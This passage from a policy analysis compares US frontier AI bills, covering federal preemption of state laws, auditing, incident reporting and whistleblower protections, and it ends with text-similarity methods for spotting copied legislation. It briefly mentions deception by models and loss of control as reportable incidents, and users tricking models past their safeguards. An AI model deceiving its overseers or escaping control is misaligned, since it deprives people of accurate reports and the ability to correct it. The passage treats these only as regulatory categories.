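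These changes need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California could therefore make verification compulsory before it has approved any IVOs.

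## Draft federal bills and the preemption of state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would require federally licensed auditors and turn much of California's SB 53 into national law. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, which could take away California's power to make verification compulsory.

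Bullock, a legal researcher, describes the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) as the product of months of negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan, and does not name an outside drafter. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had trouble finding a Democrat who would back any kind of preemption. Trahan said that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, persuaded her to join him. A House task force that Obernolte had helped lead came up with the idea of writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

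### Who is covered and what they must do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) runs to 269 pages, much of it about schools, jobs and research. Its rules on frontier models depend on a developer's revenue in the previous year. A developer with more than $50 million must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. One with more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire auditors.

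A developer with $50 million or less in revenue has no duties under these rules, however powerful its model. Suppose a new lab raises $3 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before it has sold anything. California would require a basic transparency report when the lab released the model, as well as incident reports. The federal draft would require neither. Revenue is a poor measure of size for AI labs because investors can pay for very large training runs years before customers do.

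The draft also has a standard that no state law contains. Auditors would have to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, or 100 deaths on average, but is expected to save 200 lives by speeding up medical research. Under a literal reading of the draft, that risk would be acceptable. The draft gives no method for estimating either number, and no guidance on people who bear the risk but get none of the benefit.

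Developers would have 15 days to report an incident to CAISI. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte lists CAISI as the recipient of the 24-hour report instead, but the bill's text does not require developers to send it there.

The draft's penalties are much heavier than California's. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that the draft may be less stringent than the state laws, because they do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The draft seems unlikely to be less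 stringent, since it also lets the government penalize several different violations on the same day.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and could sue under the federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But a federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations, and the state could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's suit too.

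### What the drafters took from SB 53

Bullock writes that some of the transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. For example, the federal definition of a safety framework keeps California's phrase "technical and organizational protocols" and drops only the word "documented" before it. Other provisions are based on California's ideas but set different rules.

| Subject | SB 53 | Federal draft | Relationship |
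|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same, starting within a year of enactment | Text reuse |
| Transparency report | Due by the release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Text reuse |
| Redactions | Company describes their character and justification | Same | Text reuse |
| Reportable incidents | Stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt; some deception by models | Stolen weights, loss of control or failed safeguards, even if nobody is hurt; no deception category | Concept reuse |
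| Risks from internal use | Large developers send summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | CAISI sets up a confidential channel; no schedule | Concept reuse |
| False statements | Ban covers statements about catastrophic risk generally | Ban covers knowing falsehoods in transparency reports | Concept reuse |
| Developers with little revenue | Basic duties | No duties at $50 million or less | New |
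| Fines | Large developers only; up to $1 million per violation | All covered developers; up to $1 million per violation per day | Same maximum, new daily count |
| Court orders | No provision | Federal and state attorneys general can seek them | New |
| Quality of published documents | No minimum | Commerce Department can set one | New compared with SB 53 |
| Duration | No end date | Three years | New |

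The list of incidents is the biggest improvement on SB 53. It brings back the duty to report thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, a duty that California and New York had both dropped. It would also have made it clearer whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

The category of failed safeguards may be too broad, however. It has no minimum level of seriousness, so a company might have to file a report whenever a user tricked a model into answering a forbidden question. CAISI could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss an important one. The Commerce Department could partly solve this problem by setting rules for the form and content of reports, but fixing the definition would be better.

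Two other changes weaken California's rules. SB 53 already requires large developers to send regular summaries of risks from internal use. The federal text directs CAISI to create a way to submit such reports but does not clearly require companies to use it, although Future of Privacy Forum presents this channel as an addition to the state laws. The federal ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's. SB 53's ban could cover a company's lie about a model's dangers in a blog post, but the federal ban would not.

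Some parts of the draft also don't fit together well. One clause directs CAISI's director to recommend updates to the definitions "in this section", although the definitions are in a separate section at the front. Trahan's office says that the Commerce Department could update key definitions by rule, but under the draft text, CAISI would recommend those updates to Congress.

A confidentiality clause could cause more trouble. It bars any government from using information to regulate a company if the company shared that information with CAISI under the list of CAISI's duties. That list includes receiving audit results and referring problems to the attorney general, so a company could argue that the clause makes its own audit unusable against it. The clause would make sense in a bill about voluntary cooperation with CAISI, and it may be left over from one.

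### The three-year bar on state laws

The draft would bar states and cities from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. States and cities could still apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability, and regulate a model's release and what happens afterward.

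Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" two other California laws. It would preempt all of AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between the two words. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its law. However, the federal draft includes a replacement for SB 53, while it has only voluntary standards or narrower rules to replace the other two California laws.

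Nobody can be sure how many other state laws would be preempted, because no existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by banning the release of models not trained in a particular way.

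On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Colorado law on automated decisions and parts of Texas's AI law. Laws protecting children from chatbots are harder to classify. A state may write such a law for the company that offers the chatbot, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development.

California could argue that SB 53's incident reporting rules survive preemption, because they cover models already on the market and the draft federal bill leaves states free to regulate activities after release. The drafters could settle the question by listing the laws they mean to displace.

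The draft would preempt more state law than it replaces. Its federal duties cover frontier models from developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while its bar on state laws covers every AI model. Trahan's office defends preempting AB 2013, which requires training data summaries from developers of any size, as a way to spare startups and open-source developers. That argument is reasonable for AB 2013 but much weaker for a Texas law against training a model to produce child sexual abuse material, a law Bullock thinks the draft would displace.

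The draft would also apparently block state laws a year before its most important federal duties took effect. If it became law on March 1, 2027, its bar on state laws would apparently start immediately and last until March 1, 2030. Companies would have until March 1, 2028, to publish a federal safety framework and hire an auditor, and both duties would also end in March 2030. States would therefore lose their own rules for three years, while the most important federal ones would apply for about two. During the first year, companies would not have to keep their existing frameworks online, though careful ones probably would.

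### The case for one federal rule

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. Insurance Journal reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, also called for a national standard. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that the Business Software Alliance also supported the draft.

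In June 2026, the three states' rules were still so similar that the largest developers had fairly few differences to deal with. A federal law would spare them some registrations, fees and differing deadlines, but these are minor burdens for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The better argument for preemption concerns the laws that states might pass next. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so it has to satisfy the strictest state on every point. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and the Massachusetts Senate then voted for outside evaluations every four months. Even if each duty may be sensible by itself, ten states could each add one, and no legislature would be responsible for the total. People in Ohio would also be affected by the decisions of legislators they cannot vote for.

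The need for expertise is an even stronger reason for federal rules. Bullock expects that advanced AI may soon need serious regulation for national security, which only the federal government could carry out, and that an agency would need years to acquire the skills. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Bullock also says that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, which California has no realistic way to improve. The draft could make such existing duties more useful by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality.

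In June, with no such law in place, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he takes no position on whether the danger justified the restriction. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the episode as an example of the uncertainty that companies and governments face without a clear statute.

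CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law, and it suggested that the states' experience could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that preempts state laws. But the states had little experience to offer when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, because SB 53 had been in force for only five months and New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect.

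These arguments support a federal law more strongly than they support preemption. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and set minimum standards while letting states go further. Companies would pay for some duplication, but the federal government would gain the same expertise as it would with preemption. Only resolving the complaint about accumulating state duties requires preemption, and Congress could address much of that complaint by preempting only the state rules that federal law replaces.

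Bullock reached a similar conclusion. He considered the draft the best publicly introduced federal framework for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. If it had displaced only SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, he would have considered it a very reasonable compromise.

### The opposition

In November 2025, before the draft Great American AI Act appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, partly because California has no systematic way to check whether companies obey it. The draft addresses that complaint by requiring audits twice a year. ARI still opposed it, and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws.

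ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI's two positions are consistent, because a law that is good as a minimum standard can still be bad as a maximum. SB 53's drafters made many concessions to get it passed in one state. If Congress adopts their text and forbids anything stronger, those concessions to its opponents in California could bind all fifty states.

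Other critics cared more about subjects the draft leaves out. Public Citizen listed employment discrimination, consumer fraud, young people's mental health and deepfakes among them. The draft would leave states free to regulate most uses of AI, which weakens this objection, though it has more force where a state wants developers to prevent a harm during training. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, rejected any preemption of state power over AI development or use, even in exchange for serious federal regulation.

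Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a useful test, and the draft fails it during the first year. It also fails for small developers and for models below the frontier. After the first year, it would probably pass for the largest developers, since the federal audits go further than anything a state had enacted.

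The most serious objection is that the ban would block state laws that have not been written yet. Bullock expects AI to become more dangerous over the three years of the ban, and expects states to become willing to pass laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. He adds that states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If the federal rules proved too weak in 2028, states could not pass stronger ones, and Congress might not do so either.

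Trahan's office presents the three-year limit as a safeguard because it would force Congress to revisit the subject. But the bar on state laws, the transparency rules and the audits each have their own expiry clause, so a later Congress could renew the bar and let the rules and audits lapse. A single clause that made all three expire or continue together would be a better safeguard.

### Preemption without Congress

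Preemption had already failed in Congress twice. In 2025 its supporters cut the proposed moratorium from ten years to five, but the Senate still removed it. They then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this failed too.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and providing for a litigation task force to do so. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

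Both methods have legal weaknesses. To defeat SB 53 in court, the government would have to show that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids it, which is difficult when Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Courts also expect conditions on federal grants to relate to the grants' purpose, and rural broadband has little to do with safety frameworks. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, threatened to sue the administration. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately. By June, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

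Despite the order, Hochul signed New York's rewritten law in March 2026 and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July, although the order's threat may have discouraged legislators in other states. The White House went back to Congress in March to ask for preemption legislation. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary program that gives federal agencies up to 30 days to test new models for cybersecurity risks before release.

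### The draft's prospects and its successor

The draft faced obstacles from the start. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, while the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House. Bullock thought neither party's leaders supported it. Broadband Breakfast was more hopeful because Obernolte chairs the House Republican Policy Committee and had a Democratic partner.

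Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed a broader, competing national framework called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Bullock also singled out the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as one of the few federal bills that were more than inoffensive.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after releasing their draft. The Act requires an annual audit of compliance, while the draft had auditors report twice a year and also judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

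## Whistleblower protections across the bills

People who work on an AI model may learn that it is dangerous before any auditor or official does. They risk their jobs by reporting the danger, and ordinary whistleblower law may not protect them, because it often covers only reports of illegal acts and many dangerous ways of developing AI are legal.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The law does not protect contractors, whom frontier AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behavior, or employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Before SB 53, no law required companies to test powerful models, so an employee fired for telling the state that a company had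 barely tested one would probably have had no claim under this section.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. That June, he and 12 others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who spoke to outsiders after internal processes had failed. In September, Saunders told a Senate hearing that departing OpenAI staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that they had signed, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

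National Law Review wrote that SB 1047 took notable steps toward what the letter wanted. But since at least March 2024, the bill had included protections for employees who report violations, so the idea did not come from the letter.

### The clauses compared

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". SB 53, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, also covers some dangers that break no law, but it protects far fewer people. In the table comparing the clauses, the RAISE Act row covers the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and the amended law of 2026. It does not cover Alex Bores's original bill of March 2025, which did have a whistleblower clause. His memo summarized that clause as a ban on firing employees who flag risks.

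| Bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Internal anonymous channel | Limits on contracts | Remedies and burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | All employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical harm risks | Violations of the bill's safety duties; unreasonable risks of critical harm, even if lawful | Attorney general or labor commissioner | Yes, including for contractors' staff | Employment terms may not prevent a report | Temporary injunctions; no rule on burden of proof |
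| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Yes, at large developers | No contract may prevent a protected report | Injunctions and legal fees; burden shifts to the company |
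| RAISE Act, June 2025 and amended law | No clause | No clause | No clause | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as SB 53 | Same dangers as SB 53; violations of the Illinois law | Same as SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Yes, at large developers | Same as SB 53 | None in the law itself |
| Michigan HB 4668 | All employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks | Critical risks | Federal or state authorities | Yes | None | Damages, reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and injunctions; burden on the employee |
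| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses; violations of federal law; apparently other dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or managers | None mentioned in summaries | No waivers or forced arbitration | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 reused a phrase from SB 1047 with almost the opposite effect. SB 1047 extended protection to contractors and unpaid advisors by counting them as employees if they were involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm, and Michigan's bill uses the phrase in the same way. In SB 53, the phrase limits protection to employees who do this work, which excludes most of a company's workforce.

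SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in other respects. SB 1047's clause banned retaliation only for reports to two state officials, while SB 53's also covers reports to managers and federal authorities. A covered employee who sues only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also grant a temporary injunction while the case continues. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the judge must consider whether the company's action might frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction.

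It is less clear how much money a whistleblower could recover. The clause provides for legal fees but does not mention damages or set a deadline for suing, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicted expensive litigation over both omissions. LawAI expects whistleblowers to be able to claim damages, since SB 53 keeps every remedy available under other state laws. SB 53's $1 million civil penalty does not apply to retaliation. The general Labor Code sets the fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

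Illinois's SB 315 copies SB 53's prohibition on retaliation almost word for word but leaves out that bill's provisions on legal fees, burden of proof and injunctions. It also creates no private right to sue over violations, and its list of violations that carry civil penalties does not include retaliation. A company that fired a covered employee for warning the attorney general would break the law, but SB 315 does not clearly let anyone collect damages or penalties from the company. The employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

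This weakness probably comes from combining two states' texts. The ban on private lawsuits closely follows a sentence in New York's amended RAISE Act, where it does not harm whistleblowers because that law has no whistleblower protections to enforce. In Illinois, the ban appears alongside a whistleblower clause from California that depends largely on employees being able to sue.

Illinois's drafters made a second mistake in the public-records exemption. The law exempts employee reports made under "Section 30" from disclosure, but the whistleblower clause is Section 20. Section 30 only says that the law's duties add to those in other laws. Another exemption might still keep a report private, but an employee thinking of making one would have reason to worry.

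Michigan's bill protects more people than California's or Illinois's law does, but they would find its protections hard to use. The bill gives an employee 90 days to sue and caps the fine for retaliation at $500. It also requires anyone who sues to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that they were "about to make" a protected report. That test makes sense for someone fired before they could report, but the bill also applies it to people who had already reported.

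These terms probably did not come from the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506*, which HB 4668 otherwise follows closely. The March 2025 amendment to *HB3506* defined retaliation broadly, as any action that a reasonable employee would find materially adverse. Michigan's drafters replaced this with a list of specific acts, such as discharge and threats. They may have been following Michigan's general whistleblower law of 1980, which HB 4668 mentions.

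Legislators elsewhere have also combined safety plans with whistleblower protections. Utah's *AI Transparency Act*, introduced in 2026, would have required both for frontier models.

### How SB 53 lost its contractors

SB 53's whistleblower protections covered many more people until September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature before that month's amendments described protections for employees and contractors, and San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also included board members and corporate officers. Between September 2 and 5, amendments removed every group except employees, then limited the protections to employees with safety responsibilities. The next analysis for the Legislature mentioned only employees.

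San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the new definition. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson said his office was unable to answer. Letters that the Senate Rules Committee released show that opponents had strongly objected to the early protections. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. None of this shows who proposed the definition.

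The best explanation came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and trade secrets, and that protecting too many people might let more of them use the law unfairly. His account is fairly good evidence that companies pushed for narrower protections, because he campaigned for the bill and was explaining a concession that weakened it.

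However, protecting trade secrets was a poor reason to exclude so many people, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not to journalists. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires the state to strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. LawAI lists a better argument among the clause's advantages, which is that people who work on safety are likely to make better-informed reports. But other employees can see dangerous practices too. For example, a software engineer might discover that someone had altered the safety team's test results.

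Two groups that had supported early drafts, The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the change. San Francisco Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no law. Those laws and California's law for health care workers already protected reports about lawful safety practices, although Wiener had said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to do so.

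SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable risk, so they do not have to wait for a disaster. The newspaper was wrong to suggest that most reports are protected only after someone has been hurt. It seems to have confused catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm and which help determine which employees qualify. When the newspaper asked Wiener about this, he said he thought the law covered reports made before or after harm, and the text supports that reading.

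Under SB 53, a whistleblower needs reasonable cause to believe a danger exists, not proof, but the danger must be very large. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a danger to 40 people, and also one that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. As LawAI points out, it also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it does. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law does not require that proof, but employees who are unsure whether a danger is big enough may still decide to say nothing.

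The newspaper also misread a clause in SB 53 that only prevents a fall in a company's share price from counting toward the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic. It suggested that the clause stops whistleblowers from suing over a fall in the value of their shares. The newspaper was right that the law does not mention companies taking back equity. But SB 53 bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so a company could not use an agreement like the one Saunders described to stop a safety evaluator from going to the attorney general. It might still use one to stop the evaluator from criticizing the company in public.

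### Does general California law fill the gap?

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the narrow definition. SB 53 explicitly preserves their right under that section to report violations of the new law.

Protecting employees who report lawbreaking works well when a company has broken SB 53, because the law made many previously legal but dangerous practices illegal. Any employee, including a receptionist, now has legal protection when reporting that a company has ignored its published safety framework, concealed an incident it had to report, or misled the public about catastrophic risk. Before SB 53, an employee who reported a broken safety promise might have had no legal protection.

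SB 53 doesn't protect an ordinary engineer who reports a danger that breaks neither a law nor the company's framework, so the engineer's protection depends on how the company worded that framework. If the company promises three weeks of testing before each release, the engineer can report it for stopping after two days, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, the engineer may have no violation to report. SB 53 also lets the company replace the specific promise with the vague one.

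Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company under a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but they would have to risk reporting before knowing whether the court would agree.

Even employees may not know whether they are covered, because "responsible for" could be read broadly or narrowly. LawAI notes that in the whistleblower part of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover anyone who helps protect the company's data, while a narrow one would cover only part of the safety team. The broad reading would be harder to defend in Illinois, whose definition includes a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

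### Why New York has no clause

New York legislators removed the whistleblower clause from the RAISE Act before they passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later replaced the bill's text with that of California's SB 53, but left out SB 53's employee protections. The New York State Senate's amendment provides only that the law does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law.

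The amended law does not explain why it has no whistleblower clause, but legislators probably thought one was unnecessary because New York's general labor law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, the labor law also covers contractors, and a danger of significant harm to even one person can be enough. On both points it protects whistleblowers better than SB 53 does.

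Existing law therefore fills most of the gap. But the RAISE Act does not require companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel, give regular updates to the person who used it, or show employees' warnings to directors. It also keeps incident reports out of public records but has no similar rule for employees' reports.

New York's protections may also do little for people who work elsewhere. A state's labor law generally covers jobs in that state, and LawAI notes that California's applies only to employment contracts under California law. An engineer in San Francisco could not count on New York's more generous law just because her employer sells its model in New York.

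### Three people with the same warning

Suppose a large frontier developer promises "appropriate" testing for biological risks in its framework. Its managers then cut the tests on a new model from three weeks to two days, which breaks no law and no promise. Ana evaluates models on the company's safety team, Ben is an engineer who maintains its training software, and Chloe does the same work as Ana but as an independent contractor. All three have good reason to believe that the model could help a beginner release a virus that kills thousands of people. They warn the authorities, and the company fires Ana and Ben and ends Chloe's contract.

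The table assumes that each of them works in the state whose law applies.

| Law or bill | Ana, safety evaluator | Ben, engineer | Chloe, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Protected, according to the bill's memo | Protected, according to the bill's memo | Unclear from the memo |
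| RAISE Act, June 2025 and amended law | Protected by general state law | Protected by general state law | Apparently protected by general state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Protected, but must seek a remedy under another law | Must rely on general state law | Must rely on other law |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |

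California's law treats Ana and Chloe differently although they know the same things and report the same danger. If the framework had promised three weeks of testing, Ben could have reported the company for breaking SB 53, and section 1102.5 would have protected him. Chloe would still have had no protection. Ben could tell Ana what he knows and let her report it, but SB 53 would not clearly protect him for telling her.

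Chloe's problem will probably become more common. Illinois requires outside audits from 2028, and California is setting up a system of independent evaluators. These outsiders will see much of what happens inside AI companies, but LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. A company could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's contract.

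Ana also has to be careful about how she raises her concern. SB 53 lets her use her employer's anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. The company must then update her every month and share her warning with its officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused of wrongdoing. But the law does not forbid the company from trying to identify her, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel. If the company identifies and fires her, the ban on retaliation applies only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. So if she reports an honest suspicion on thin evidence, she may be entitled to use the channel but have no claim under SB 53 afterward.

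A state can protect a whistleblower without having the power to act on her report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. He can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 1047 would have let him publish a redacted version if he thought this served the public interest. Michigan's bill goes furthest by letting its attorney general ask a court to stop the danger itself.

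### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, could protect AI whistleblowers throughout the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and four Democrats. In 2024 he wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's nondisclosure, severance and non-disparagement agreements, according to his office.

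The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI. California's SB 53 does not specifically list weak security as something employees may report, so an evaluator there would have to connect it to a catastrophic risk or to a violation of the law.

The federal bill also covers reports of an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law related to AI. It seems to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, too. BillTrack50's summary mentions people with legitimate concerns about risks to public safety, health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, only that they had acted in good faith.

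According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let whistleblowers report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Those who lost their jobs could win them back and receive double the pay they had missed. PolicyRisk adds that the bill would protect people who help with investigations or testify in court. It would also void contracts that waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration. Because it covers former employees and contractors as well as current ones, it would do more than SB 53 about the kind of exit agreement that Saunders described.

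The bill has had broad support but little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill. In May 2026, BillTrack50 listed no action since the bill was referred to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The National Whistleblower Center was still asking people to sign a petition for it in September 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

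The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 could also affect whistleblowers by displacing state laws on AI development. California's general labor law, including section 1102.5, should survive because the draft does not displace general laws. SB 53's whistleblower clause is harder to classify because it regulates how companies treat employees but applies only to frontier developers. If a court struck it down along with the rest of SB 53, section 1102.5 would still protect employees who reported violations of the new federal rules. But employees would have fewer violations to report during the first year, before companies had to publish a federal framework.

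### Use of the protections in 2026

The public does not yet know how many people used SB 53's protections in their first year, because the attorney general's first anonymized totals are not due until January 1, 2027, the same day Illinois's protections start.

California's first figures will be hard to interpret. They will include only reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed, so they may omit an engineer who reports a violation under section 1102.5 or an evaluator who warns only her manager. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that they are handling concerns internally, or that employees do not trust the law to protect them. Retaliation lawsuits would better show whether the protections work, because judges would have to decide who counts as a covered employee and what a company owes someone it punished.

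## How copied text is detected, and two definitions compared across the bills

Anyone can compare two bills by reading them side by side, but researchers who want to find copying among thousands of bills need software. A common method splits each text into overlapping sequences of words and measures how many sequences the two texts share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different sequences found in both texts by the number found in either:

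J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the texts have all their sequences in common and 0 if they have none.

For example, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, as AGORA reproduces it, refers to "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has "the creation or release of" the same list of weapons. Each clause has 12 words, and so ten three-word sequences. The clauses share seven of these, because the one changed word appears in three sequences in each. Together they contain 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 different sequences, so the index is 7/13, or about 0.54.

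An alignment program handles small edits better. It lines up two texts, adds points for matching words, subtracts them for mismatches and gaps, and finds the passage with the highest score. With one point for a match and minus one for a mismatch, the weapons clauses score 11 − 1 = 10 out of a possible 12. Alignment is slow, so researchers often use a quicker method first to pick out the bills worth aligning.

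A high score can be weak evidence of copying. Lawyers have used "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" for years, and two drafters could easily choose it independently. SB 53's definition of a safety framework scores only 0.18 against the opening of the matching definition in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but both begin with "documented technical and organizational protocols", a much more distinctive phrase. Illinois's failed HB 3506 of 2025 uses it too. SB 1047 is older than both HB 3506 and SB 53, so California did not need to borrow the phrase from Illinois.

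### Studies of copied bills

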